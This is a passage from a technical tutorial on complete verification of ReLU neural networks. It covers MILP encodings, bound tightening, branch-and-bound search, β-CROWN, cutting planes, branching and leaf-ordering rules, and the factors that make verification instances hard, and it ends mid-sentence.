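At r = 1, the margin in the example never falls below 0.2, but no choice of multipliers raises the triangle relaxation's bound above −0.3. Splitting the allowed inputs at x = 0.5 removes the error. For x ≤ 0.5, the second unit outputs 0, so f = 0.2 + ReLU(x), which is at least 0.2. For x ≥ 0.5, both units are active and f = 1.2 − x, which is also at least 0.2. Every allowed input belongs to one of these cases, so the property holds. Complete verifiers split cases in the same way for networks with thousands of units, where the difficulty is keeping the number of cases small.

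### The MILP encoding

One way to split cases is to leave the work to a general MILP solver. For an unstable unit with input t between l and u and output y, Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. Four inequalities then describe the unit:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or a = 1.

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ t, and y ≥ t, so y = t. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, and y ≥ 0, so y = 0. In each case, the other two inequalities only ensure that t has the right sign and stays within its range, so the encoding is exact. Stable units do not need the variable a.

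If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities describe the triangle relaxation. A MILP solver starts from this relaxation and fixes the binary variables one at a time to 0 or 1, solving a linear program after each.

The limits l and u are coefficients in the encoding, so loose limits weaken the relaxation. Several early verifiers replaced both with one number M, the larger of −l and u. The encoding is still exact when a is restricted to 0 and 1, but the triangle is larger. At r = 1, the second unit's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so M = 1.5. This raises the upper line from y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4 to y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 and y₁ = 0, the relaxed margin can now fall to 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.8, down from −0.3, so the triangle no longer improves on interval arithmetic.

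In their 2017 paper, Tjeng and colleagues measured what this does to run time. They verified a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs at a radius of 0.1, removing one feature of their verifier at a time:

| Version | Computing ranges | Solving the MILP | Total | Mean nodes searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 2 |
| Linear programs for every range | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 2 |
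| Ranges valid for all images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 |
| Symmetric limits | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The times are means per image. With symmetric limits, the total time was about 1,300 times as long, and 3% of the runs still hit the time limit. About 97% of that total went into computing ranges and the rest into the search, probably because the weaker encoding is also used in the linear programs that compute the ranges of later layers.

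These times are for the tools of 2017. Users of MILP solvers can now take the ranges from bound propagation. In *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026), for example, α-CROWN computes them before the MILP solver starts.

### Tightening the ranges

A verifier tightens a unit's range by minimising and maximising the unit's input over a relaxation of the earlier layers. This requires two optimisation problems per unit, many of which are unnecessary. If the upper end of the range is at most 0, the unit outputs 0 for every allowed input, so a better lower end would change nothing. Likewise, a better upper end would change nothing if the lower end is at least 0.

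Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for units whose range still includes both negative and positive values. They also skip the linear programs for the first layer, where interval arithmetic is exact because the inputs vary independently. In the table, this order halves the total time and leaves the number of nodes unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to the rival labels. If one rival's score lies between 1 and 4 and another's between −2 and 0.5, the second can never be the highest, so the verifier can drop it. On the classifier in the table, this eliminated 6.6 labels per image on average.

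A range needs to be valid only for the allowed inputs of the current query. Ranges that hold for every valid image can be computed once and reused, but with them the solver searched 650 nodes per image instead of two (third row). That row excludes the 3,593 seconds it took to compute the reusable ranges.

A solver can also run out of time on a tightening problem. It then has the value of the best solution it has found and a bound it has proved, and the verifier can safely pass on only the proved bound. At r = 1.3, for example, the largest value of the second unit's input, x − 0.5, is 0.8. Suppose the solver stops after finding x = 0.4, with a value of −0.1, and proving that the maximum is at most 1. Using −0.1 as the upper bound would wrongly exclude inputs that the unit can receive, while 1 is loose but valid.

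- If the verifier uses 1 as the upper end, the range is valid but a little loose. The triangle relaxation's bound on the margin falls from −0.6 to about −0.73.
- If it uses −0.1, the unit appears to be stably inactive. The margin then reduces to 0.2 + ReLU(x), which is never below 0.2, and the verifier "proves" a property that the input x = 1.3 violates.

The second error is hard to notice because every later step is correct given the wrong range. The safe lower end is likewise a number that the solver has proved to be no greater than the minimum. If a solver stops without a proved bound, as one that works on the original variables of a linear program may, the verifier should keep its previous range.

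### Branch and bound step by step

Specialised verifiers run their own search over cases, so they can choose the relaxation, the order and the hardware. The search builds a tree whose root is the original problem. Each leaf is a subproblem in which some units have fixed phases. The verifier stores each open leaf with its lower bound, and it also stores U, the lowest margin found so far at an actual input.

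1. Bound the root. If its lower bound is positive or U is negative, the run is over.
2. Choose an open leaf, usually the one with the lowest bound, because the global lower bound cannot rise until that leaf's bound does.
3. Split the leaf. Pick a unit that is still unstable there and create two children, one with t ≥ 0 and y = t, the other with t ≤ 0 and y = 0.
4. Bound each child with a relaxation that includes its fixed phases. Run the network on a promising input from the child to see whether U falls.
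5. Prune. Discard a child if its lower bound is positive or if no allowed input produces its combination of phases. In a search for the value of f*, discard it only if its lower bound is at least U, or within ε of U. Every other child becomes an open leaf.
6. Update the global lower bound to the minimum over all open leaves.
7. If no open leaf remains, the property holds. If U is negative, it fails. Otherwise return to step 2, unless a limit on time or on the gap ends the run.

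At r = 1, the root of the example has a bound of −0.3. Splitting on the second unit gives two children, each with a bound of 0.2, and the run ends after one round.

A split on the first unit helps only if the verifier recomputes the second unit's range. With the old range, from −1.5 to 0.5, both children still have the bound −0.3. With recomputed ranges, the second unit is stably inactive for x ≤ 0. For x ≥ 0 its input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which lowers its upper line to y₂ ≤ x/2. Both children then have the bound 0.2. Recomputing all ranges at every leaf takes time, so a verifier has to decide how often the tighter bounds justify it.

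The parent's bound also holds for its children, because every input in a child is also in the parent. A verifier can keep the higher of the parent's and the child's bound. This is useful in α,β-CROWN, where a split sometimes makes the computed bound worse because it also changes the slopes of the lower lines. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN on five networks. On four of them, 97 to 99% of the paths from root to leaf had no drop in the bound. On the fifth, a digit classifier with four hidden layers, the figure was only 72%.

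Most verifiers use PGD to find the upper bound. E-Globe, the verifier of Li, Kazi and colleagues, instead solves a nonlinear program that represents each ReLU exactly. A split changes only a few constraints, so the solver can start from the previous solution, which made it two to five times faster on the case they report. On 100 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.01, its upper bounds were on average 0.0005 from f*, compared with 0.17 for PGD. But PGD took about two milliseconds per image, while the nonlinear solver could take up to 30 seconds. Li, Kazi and colleagues also count an upper bound from PGD only when it finds a counterexample, although the margin at any allowed input is a valid upper bound.

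### Why the lowest leaf determines the global bound

The smallest margin over all allowed inputs, f*, is the smallest of the leaves' minima. A number is therefore a lower bound on f* only if it is a lower bound for every leaf, which is why step 6 takes a minimum.

At r = 1.3, the leaf with x ≤ 0.5 has a bound of 0.2 and the leaf with x ≥ 0.5 has a bound of −0.1. The minimum, −0.1, equals f*. A verifier that used the maximum, 0.2, would declare the property proved even though x = 1.3 is a counterexample.

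The E-Globe preprint of February 2026 contains this slip. Line 14 of Algorithm 1 sets the global lower bound to the maximum of the old value and the two children's bounds. Suppose someone runs the algorithm as printed at r = 1.3, and the local solver has settled on the plateau left of zero, where the margin is 0.2. After the first split, the lower bound also becomes 0.2. The gap is then zero, so the loop ends and the algorithm returns "Safe". The paper's commentary on line 14 mentions an update based on all remaining subdomains, which would be correct with a minimum. The mistake may therefore be only in the printed pseudocode, and a later version may have corrected it.

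A leaf discarded with a bound of 0.05 may contain inputs with a margin of 0.05, so discarded leaves can affect the proved lower bound on f*. While some open leaf has a bound of zero or less, the lowest bound overall comes from an open leaf, and the discarded leaves make no difference. Once no open leaves remain, the proved lower bound on f* is the lowest bound among the discarded leaves. Reporting a value as well as a verdict therefore requires storing that number during the run.

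Taking a maximum is correct when both bounds apply to the same set of inputs, for example when two relaxations bound the same leaf.

### Using the split constraints: β-CROWN

Fixing a unit's phase makes the unit linear, which removes its relaxation error, and adds a constraint on the leaf's inputs, such as t ≥ 0. Ordinary bound propagation benefits only from the first effect, because it ends by minimising a linear function over the whole box.

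At r = 1, the leaf in which the first unit is active and the second is inactive contains the inputs from 0 to 0.5. On this leaf, f = 0.2 + x, which has a minimum of 0.2. But over the whole box, 0.2 + x falls to −0.8 at x = −1, which is outside the leaf.

β-CROWN brings the constraint in through a multiplier, β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 in this leaf, subtracting βx from the margin can only lower it, so

f(x) ≥ 0.2 + (1 − β)x ≥ 0.2 − |1 − β|.

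| β | Lower bound for the leaf |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | −0.3 |

As with the multipliers of the previous section, every admissible β gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent searches for a good β. In a deeper network, the constraint is usually on a hidden unit. When the backward pass reaches that unit's layer, it adds −βt to its weighted sum, then carries this term back to the inputs with the others. Bounding a leaf therefore takes little more computation than a plain propagation, and a GPU can bound a large batch of leaves at once.

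### Whether the search must end

Splitting on ReLUs ends after finitely many steps. Each split fixes the phase of one more unit, so with K unstable units no path has more than K splits, and the tree has at most 2^K leaves. Once all phases in a leaf are fixed, a linear program finds the exact minimum there. If the minimum is positive, the property holds throughout the leaf. If it is negative, the point that attains it is a counterexample. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) give a version of this argument in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Their proof of soundness also requires that the leaves cover every combination of phases and that each leaf's lower bound be valid.

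The argument fails if the verifier does not solve the last linear program exactly. In the leaf of the β table, both phases are fixed, so no relaxation error is left, yet the bound is −0.8 when β is 0, even though the leaf contains no counterexample. The basic algorithm that Ren and colleagues give returns "false", meaning a violation, whenever a fully split leaf has a negative bound, which is correct only if that bound is exact. It is safer to pass the leaf to a linear programming solver and run the network on the solution before reporting anything.

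A verifier can also split on inputs, by cutting the range of one coordinate in half. The boxes get smaller, and all relaxations get tighter with them. Even interval arithmetic then proves the example's property at r = 1, after four splits:

| Box | Interval bound |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.2 |
| 0.875 to 1 | 0.075 |

In this network, the interval bound for a box of width w is at most w below the true minimum in the box. In general, the error is at most some constant times the width of the box. So if the search keeps halving the widest side of the box with the lowest bound, the gap falls below any given ε > 0 after finitely many splits. The search also determines the sign of f*, provided f* is not zero.

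If f* is zero, input splitting may never end. At r = 1.2, a box from a to 1.2 with a ≥ 0.5 has the interval bound a − 1.2, which is negative however narrow the box is. A single split on the second ReLU gives the exact minimum of 0.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a digit image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Tjeng and colleagues suggest using input splitting to supplement a MILP solver when halving the input domain would make many ReLUs stable.

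### Cutting planes

Splitting improves the bound of one leaf at a time, but a cutting plane, or cut, can improve many leaves together. A cut is an extra inequality that excludes part of the relaxation without excluding any real counterexample. The inequality y₁ ≥ 2y₂ from the previous section is a multi-neuron cut, meaning it relates the outputs of several units. It proves the example's property at r = 1 without any split.

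A cut is valid only for the inputs from which the verifier derived it. Suppose r = 1.3 and the verifier splits the input range at x = 1. The inequality y₁ ≥ 2y₂ holds in the box from −1.3 to 1 but fails in the box from 1 to 1.3, since y₁ = 1.3 and 2y₂ = 1.6 at x = 1.3. If the verifier used the inequality in the second box, it would wrongly conclude that the margin there is at least 0.2, when the true minimum is −0.1. Cuts derived at the root apply throughout the tree, while those derived from a leaf's tighter ranges apply only to that leaf and its descendants.

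BICCOS, which Zhou and colleagues developed for α,β-CROWN in 2024, derives cuts from leaves that the search has already verified. If the verifier rules out counterexamples in a leaf where unit 3 is active and unit 7 is inactive, then every counterexample must satisfy a₃ ≤ a₇ in the MILP variables. This inequality can strengthen the relaxation in parts of the tree where neither unit has been split. A combination of fewer phases excludes more cases, so BICCOS drops some of the leaf's phases and checks whether the rest still suffice for the proof.

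Such a cut holds for all counterexamples but not for all allowed inputs, so the minimum of the relaxation with the cut may exceed f*. At r = 0.8, the leaf with x ≤ 0.5 has the bound 0.2, so the verifier settles it and adds the cut a₂ = 1. The relaxation with this cut has a minimum of 0.4, attained at x = 0.8. The property holds, but 0.4 is not a lower bound on f*, which is 0.2. The valid lower bound is the smaller of 0.4 and the excluded leaf's bound, 0.2.

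Every extra constraint also makes each bound slower to compute, so a verifier has to limit the number of cuts it keeps.

### Which unit to split

A poor split near the root doubles the work below it. Branching rules estimate which split will raise the bounds most, and differ mainly in how much computation this takes. BaBSR estimates the improvement for every unstable unit from its range and the biases, without computing bounds for any child. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the default in α,β-CROWN, shortlists units by these scores, then computes a fast dual bound for both children of each candidate. In the example at r = 1, with the old ranges kept, this calculation would give −0.3 for a split on the first unit and 0.2 for a split on the second.

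E-Globe adds a bonus to the FSB score for splits that agree with the phases at the best input found so far. On one difficult CIFAR-10 instance, the lower bound rose faster than with plain FSB, and the difference was clear after about 200 rounds. One instance is weak evidence of how the rule performs in general.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate two levels of splits. For each candidate, the verifier tries both phases, splits once more inside each and scores the results. In Marabou, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other units that become stable on the two sides. This formula favours balanced splits, so five and five score about 2.3, while nine and one score about 0.8. Because these trials take a lot of computation, the verifier makes them only near the top of the tree and then returns to its usual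 rule.

The trials can also tighten ranges. If a unit's input is at least 0.1 in one case of a trial split and at least 0.3 in the other, it is at least 0.1 in the whole leaf, so the unit is stably active. The verifier must take the looser of the two limits within one trial split, but it may take the tightest result across trial splits on different units, because each split covers the whole leaf. The paper's algorithm does this correctly, though its proof sketch swaps maximum and minimum. The step is also sound in α,β-CROWN, because the looser of two valid limits is still valid, but the new limit is not guaranteed to improve on the old one. Davis and colleagues leave the step out of α,β-CROWN because a split can loosen the bounds there, which they consider to make the step unsound.

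They tested the method in Marabou on 2,355 instances with 30 minutes each. The largest gain was on NAP, a set of 235 instances defined by patterns of active and inactive units, where lookahead raised the number solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47, or 57% more. Elsewhere it made less difference:

| Instances in Marabou | Number | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 |
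| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Digits, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 |

Over all six sets, the number solved rose by 3%, from 1,192 to 1,228. The 57% gain also depends on the settings. When Davis and colleagues set the depth to 4 or 6 instead of 5, lookahead solved 36 of the NAP instances, still more than 30 but far fewer than the 47 solved at depth 5.

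α,β-CROWN already looks one level ahead through FSB, and lookahead increased the number of instances it solved from 617 to 619 out of 1,072. On proved instances that needed branching, the average speedup was 15 to 24%, depending on the network. The benefit appears on hard instances. With lookahead, Marabou took 66 seconds instead of 538 on one hard instance, but 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2 on an easy one.

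### Which leaf to take next

The order in which the verifier checks the leaves matters most when the property is false, since the search can stop at the first counterexample. To prove a property, the verifier has to settle every leaf.

Zhang and colleagues built their verifier, Oliva, around this difference. It scores each leaf by how negative its lower bound is and how deep it lies in the tree, and favours those that look likely to contain a counterexample. Depth matters because a deep leaf has little relaxation error left, so a negative bound there is less likely to be caused by that error. One variant always follows this score. The other, modelled on simulated annealing, often picks a less promising branch at random early on, and does so less as the run continues.

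Oliva was tested against a baseline that uses the same relaxation and branching rule but takes leaves in the order they were created. The test set had 690 robustness problems on five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The radii were chosen so that the baseline had to split at least once. The baseline solved 276 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 307, Oliva's annealing variant solved 510 and its greedy variant solved 539. The greedy variant was up to 81 times as fast as the baseline, but the median speedup was 2.2, and on one problem it took about 50 times as long.

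Ren and colleagues, who include some of Oliva's developers, later ran both tools on 500 problems with the same five networks and time limit, and the ranking was reversed. α,β-CROWN solved 371 problems and Oliva 328. Oliva found 44 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 7 but proved only 284 properties to α,β-CROWN's 364, which fits Oliva's design. The two problem sets differ, which may account for part of the reversal. Both experiments ran on eight-core machines with no GPU mentioned, so neither shows how α,β-CROWN performs on GPUs, the hardware it was built for.

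Ren and colleagues' own method, boundary mining, is designed for finding proofs. Along a path from the root, the lower bound usually rises until it becomes positive at some depth. An ordinary search computes a bound at every depth, although only the last, positive one proves the property for that branch. Their verifier, BMiner, skips depths by fixing several units at once. Its better variant extrapolates from earlier bounds to choose how many to fix. If the bound is −2 at the root and −1 after four splits, it tries eight splits next. It then narrows the range to find the smallest depth at which the bound is positive.

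The jump skips cases that the verifier must still cover. If it has settled the leaf where units 1, 2 and 3 are all active, three cases remain: unit 1 inactive; unit 1 active and unit 2 inactive; units 1 and 2 active and unit 3 inactive. BMiner adds these to its list, so the leaves still cover every input. A wrong guess about the depth makes verification slower but does not make the proof unsound.

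The extrapolating variant solved 385 of the 500 problems, compared with 371 for α,β-CROWN, and its average time was 17 to 29% shorter, depending on the network. A simpler variant that doubles the length of its jumps saved only about 4%. The savings come from long paths, which have many depths to skip. When nearly all paths are short, the guesses tend to overshoot, and in the worst case BMiner took 16.7% longer than α,β-CROWN.

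## Judging how hard an instance will be

With the same network and the same radius, a verifier may settle one image in a fraction of a second and run for hours on the next. The worked example is small enough to show where such differences come from. The network stays the same, but the work needed to settle the property depends on r:

| r | True minimum f* | Unstable units | Minimum of the triangle relaxation | What settles the property |
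|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | the first lower bound |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | the first lower bound |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.3 | one split |
| 1.19 | 0.01 | 2 | −0.49 | one split |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | nothing, because two labels tie |
| 1.5 | −0.3 | 2 | −0.8 | an attack |

The relaxation error is zero up to r = 0.5, even though ReLU(x) is unstable. The margin adds this unit's output, so minimising the margin uses only the triangle's two lower edges, which are the graph of the ReLU. Above r = 0.5 the second unit is also unstable. The margin subtracts its output, so minimising the margin uses the triangle's upper edge, which lies above the graph. The relaxation error is then r − 0.5 until r = 1, and stays at 0.5 for larger r.

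The first lower bound proves the property only if the relaxation error is smaller than f*, which is true for radii below 0.7. The relaxation error is 0.1 at r = 0.6 and 0.5 at r = 1, but we couldn't distinguish these two instances by f* or the number of unstable units, which are the same for both.

For r from 0.7 to just under 1.2, one split on the second unit removes all the relaxation error, as it did at r = 1, so the search does not get longer as f* falls from 0.2 to 0.01. In a larger network, a split usually removes only part of the error, and the search then tends to need more splits when f* is smaller. For r above 1.2, an attack succeeds if one of its starting points is above 0.5.

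An instance therefore needs a search when its radius lies between the largest radius the relaxation can prove and the breaking radius. In the example, the relaxation can prove radii up to 0.7, which is 58% of the breaking radius of 1.2. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best fast method of the time certified less than half of the true breaking radius, and the gap was larger for deeper networks.

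### Close to the breaking radius

Just below the breaking radius, f* is positive but very small, and a numerical error larger than f* can reverse the verdict. Suppose a solver lets inputs exceed their limits by up to 10⁻⁶. At r = 1.2 − 10⁻⁷ the property holds, but the solver may return x = 1.2 + 9 × 10⁻⁷, where the margin is negative, and wrongly report a violation.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, produced such errors in current tools. They computed the breaking radius of ReLU networks with a MILP solver and set the perturbation radius to 0.999 times that value. In the example, this would give r = 1.1988 and f* = 0.0012. Several verifiers reported counterexamples although the property held. The correct answers depend on the MILP solver's own tolerances, but a margin of 0.1% should be large enough to allow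 for them. When the radius was set above the breaking radius, a popular verifier declared violated properties proved because of a bug, which its developers have since corrected.

The PGD attack is also far more likely to miss a counterexample when the image's breaking radius is close to r, as Tjeng and colleagues observed. If the attack misses, the order of the search matters. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verifier that, like Oliva, prioritises the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample.

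For a fixed network, a larger radius widens every range and loosens the relaxation. Across networks the relation can disappear, because training can compensate. The following figures from Tjeng and colleagues are for four digit classifiers with the same architecture, each trained for the radius in its row:

| r | Mean time per image | Images misclassified or breakable | Share PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|
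| 0.1 | 3.52 s | 4.38% | 4.11% |
| 0.2 | 7.32 s | 10.68% | 9.54% |
| 0.3 | 5.13 s | 25.79% | 22.70% |
| 0.4 | 5.07 s | 48.98% | 39.22% |

The time hardly changes from 0.1 to 0.4, but PGD misses 6% of the vulnerable images in the first row and 20% in the last.

### Unstable units

The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to run time. In their 2017 paper, Tjeng and colleagues compared five digit classifiers at a radius of 0.1:

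| Training and type of network | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Rival labels eliminated (mean) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 s |
| Linear relaxation, small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 s |
| PGD, small convolutional | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 s |
| PGD, fully connected | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.69 s |
| Semidefinite relaxation, fully connected | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 s |

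The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took about 39 times as long to verify as the other, according to the paper's table. The difference is described in the text as two orders of magnitude. The slowest network has about a hundredth as many ReLUs as the largest.

The number of unstable units tracks verification time better than total network size does, but not perfectly. The slowest network to verify has fewer unstable units than two of the faster networks. It is also the only network for which the verifier could not eliminate any rival labels.

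This is a correlation across only five networks. Even the two that share an architecture differ in more than their unstable units. Training also changed how many labels the verifier could eliminate, and probably changed f*.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

An experiment on causes has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, came close to this. They added a penalty to the training objective for every unit, computed from its range [l, u]:

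penalty = −tanh(1 + l·u).

If l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable and the penalty is near its minimum of −1. For example, the penalty is −0.995 for a range from 1 to 2, but 0.76 for a range from −2 to 1. Minimising the penalties therefore pushes the ranges away from zero.

They trained digit classifiers identically except for the weight on this penalty. A network trained with a large weight had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without the penalty and was 65 times as fast to verify, but its test accuracy was 1.00% lower. With weights that reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%, verification was 4 to 13 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, it was only 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast.

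The experiment shows that the penalty causes faster verification. Having fewer unstable units may not be the only reason, because the penalty may also change f* and narrow ranges that still contain zero, which tightens the relaxation. But it is well understood why fewer unstable units would help, since a stable unit never needs a split. This explanation also fits a 2025 method by Li and Nguyen, cited by Troxell and colleagues, that makes existing benchmarks harder by destabilising ReLUs while leaving the correct answers unchanged.

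Being easier to verify is not the same as being more robust. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Xiao and colleagues report:

| | Trained without the penalty | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test accuracy | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Correct and not broken by PGD | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Proved robust within 120 seconds | 7.09% | 20.27% |

The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two rows, which are 7.09% and 31.28% for the first network and 20.27% and 26.78% for the second. The penalty nearly tripled the share of images the verifier could prove robust, but the second network may well be less robust than the first.

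Sparse weights also help, because they leave fewer variables in each linear constraint. On a PGD-trained digit classifier, the verifier proved robustness for 19% of the first 100 images when given an hour per image. After the researchers penalised large weights during training and removed weights below 0.001, it proved robustness for 89.13% of all 10,000 images when given two minutes per image. Test accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.99%.

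These speedups are for the 2018 MILP verifier. The same changes may give larger or smaller speedups in verifiers that bound thousands of leaves at once on a GPU.

### Size and depth

Depth makes verification harder mainly because loose ranges in one layer loosen the ranges in the next. Xiao and colleagues compared interval arithmetic with the more exact ranges that a verifier computes. An improved form of interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable units by less than 0.4% in the first two layers of their digit classifiers, but by up to 36.8% in the third. The plain form overestimated it by up to 128.5% in the third layer.

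A deep or large network can still be easy to verify. Troxell and colleagues construct networks whose robustness they can prove mathematically, so they know the correct answer without relying on a verifier. They can also vary one source of difficulty while the property stays true. In one family, every layer multiplies the size of a perturbation by at most a fixed factor below 1. If that factor is 0.9, 20 layers reduce a perturbation to at most about 12% of its original size. All five verifiers they tested solved all 50 instances in this family.

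In another family, the first layers give the same output for every allowed input. The rest of the network can then be arbitrarily large, because it only receives one value. The four verifiers that could read these networks solved all five instances in about four to six seconds on average.

Other families are hard because the relaxation does not capture dependencies between units. For example, ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s), with s between −1 and 1, is never negative because both units receive the same s. The triangle relaxation allows it to reach −0.45 at s = −0.1, where the first output can be 0 and the second 0.45. A network that averages many such differences and adds a small positive constant is always robust, but the verifier may have to split many units to prove it. Each verifier solved between 31 and 36 of 46 convolutional instances of this kind.

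### Allowing a few pixels to change completely

The allowed set can also grow in discrete steps. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies that a label stays the same when up to k pixels take any valid value and the rest do not change. The number of ways to choose the pixels grows very quickly with k, but the worst case for a linear lower bound is easy to find, because it changes the k pixels that lower the bound most. If the bound is too low, FocusBranch splits the problem according to which pixels change.

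| Pixels changed | Ways to choose them in a digit image | Candidate instances | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 849 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 646 | 56.8% |

The last figure comes from adding up the results for the individual networks, which total 367 proofs. The time limit was 30 minutes per instance, or an hour on the largest network. That network and the one CIFAR-10 network appear only in the first row, so the decline is for the other 11 networks.

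This decline partly reflects proofs getting harder as k grows, but some of the unproved properties may also be false. The candidates exclude only images for which an attack had found a counterexample, and an attack can miss counterexamples.

One digit classifier gives a cleaner view, because FocusBranch proved every candidate on it for three, four and five pixels. The mean time rose from 8.7 to 19.6 to 49.4 seconds. The time grew less than sixfold while the number of ways to choose the pixels grew about 30,000-fold, because good bounds let the verifier settle most of the choices in large groups.

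Network size is again a poor guide to difficulty. Three of the convolutional networks have 3,604 neurons each, but at six pixels FocusBranch proved 88.7% and 76.6% of the candidates for the two that classify digits, and 40.0% for the one that classifies images of clothing.

### Hard for which verifier?

Researchers often define difficulty by the time one solver takes. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), for instance, calls a property easy if the solver takes up to 800 seconds on it, medium up to 2,400 and hard above that. These labels may not hold for another solver.

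König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, measured how much verifiers differ. He ran eight complete verifiers, five on CPUs and three on GPUs, with their default settings and a time limit of one hour. He tested them on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each. He chose tools that had ranked highly in the 2021 or 2022 competition or worked with a common interface, so the rankings are out of date.

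On 2,500 instances using digit images and ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, the best CPU verifier, VeriNet, solved 1,799 and the next best, nnenum, solved 1,754. The five verifiers together solved 1,913 instances, only 42 of which were solved by all five. Running VeriNet and nnenum in parallel, each with half the time, would have solved 1,817. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 instances, the two best CPU verifiers solved 915 and 841 alone and 963 as a pair.

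A verifier can solve the most instances in a group without solving any that the others don't. Among the GPU tools, α,β-CROWN solved the most digit instances, 2,247, but the other two together also solved all of them. Rankings also changed with the radius. On digits, Marabou was far behind most of the other CPU tools at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones.

Part of this variety has little to do with how hard the instances are mathematically. Each of the five CPU tools failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances because of an unsupported network structure or an undefined error. A failed run is therefore evidence of difficulty only if the tool could read the network and ran out of time or memory.

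The differences persist among current tools. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on a 32-core CPU server, with limits of ten minutes for their own instances and six for the two existing benchmarks at the bottom of this table:

| Instances | Number | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive phases | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | unsupported |
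| Based on exact breaking radii | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Fully connected digit classifiers | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
| Convolutional image classifiers | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

The first row contains pairs of units that are unstable individually but can never both be inactive, such as units with inputs x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1. PyRAT solved every instance in this row, and Marabou solved only two. On the convolutional classifiers, Marabou solved 20 and PyRAT solved eight. α,β-CROWN ran without its usual GPU in these tests.

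### A few runs take most of the time

A simple model of branch and bound shows how small differences in the bounds can lead to very large differences in run time. Suppose that each child of an unsettled leaf is itself unsettled with probability q, independently of the others. Let N be the expected number of nodes in the tree below an unsettled leaf, including the leaf. The leaf has two children, and each adds N nodes if it is unsettled and one if it is settled, so

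N = 1 + 2(qN + 1 − q), which gives N = (3 − 2q)/(1 − 2q) for q below 0.5.

| q | Expected number of nodes |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 11 |
| 0.45 | 21 |
| 0.49 | 101 |

At q = 0.5 the search still ends with probability 1, but the expected number of nodes is infinite. The distribution of tree sizes then has a heavy tail, and the chance of exceeding a given size falls only about tenfold when that size grows 100-fold. In a real search q changes with depth and the children are not independent, so we can use the model to explain the pattern but not to predict a particular run.

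Measured search sizes are skewed in this way. When Tjeng and colleagues removed parts of their verifier, the median number of nodes was a tenth of the mean in the version that used ranges valid for all images, and a twelfth in the version that used symmetric limits. The full verifier had a median of zero, so at least half of the images needed no search. No published study seems to have fitted a distribution to the run times of neural network verifiers, so how heavy the tails are remains an open question.

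Some of the variation comes from the solver's settings. König tuned 62 parameters of the MILP solver Gurobi and found that one configuration could be 500 times as fast as the default on one instance, yet time out on another that the default solved. He ran four configurations in parallel and stopped when the first one finished. On the classifier that was slowest in the 2017 comparison of unstable units, this reduced timeouts from 17.66% to 14.96% of images with the same total CPU time. So an instance may be hard only for a particular combination of verifier and settings.

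### Predicting difficulty before a run

Troxell and colleagues propose five numbers, which they call a difficulty profile, that one can compute before starting a verifier:

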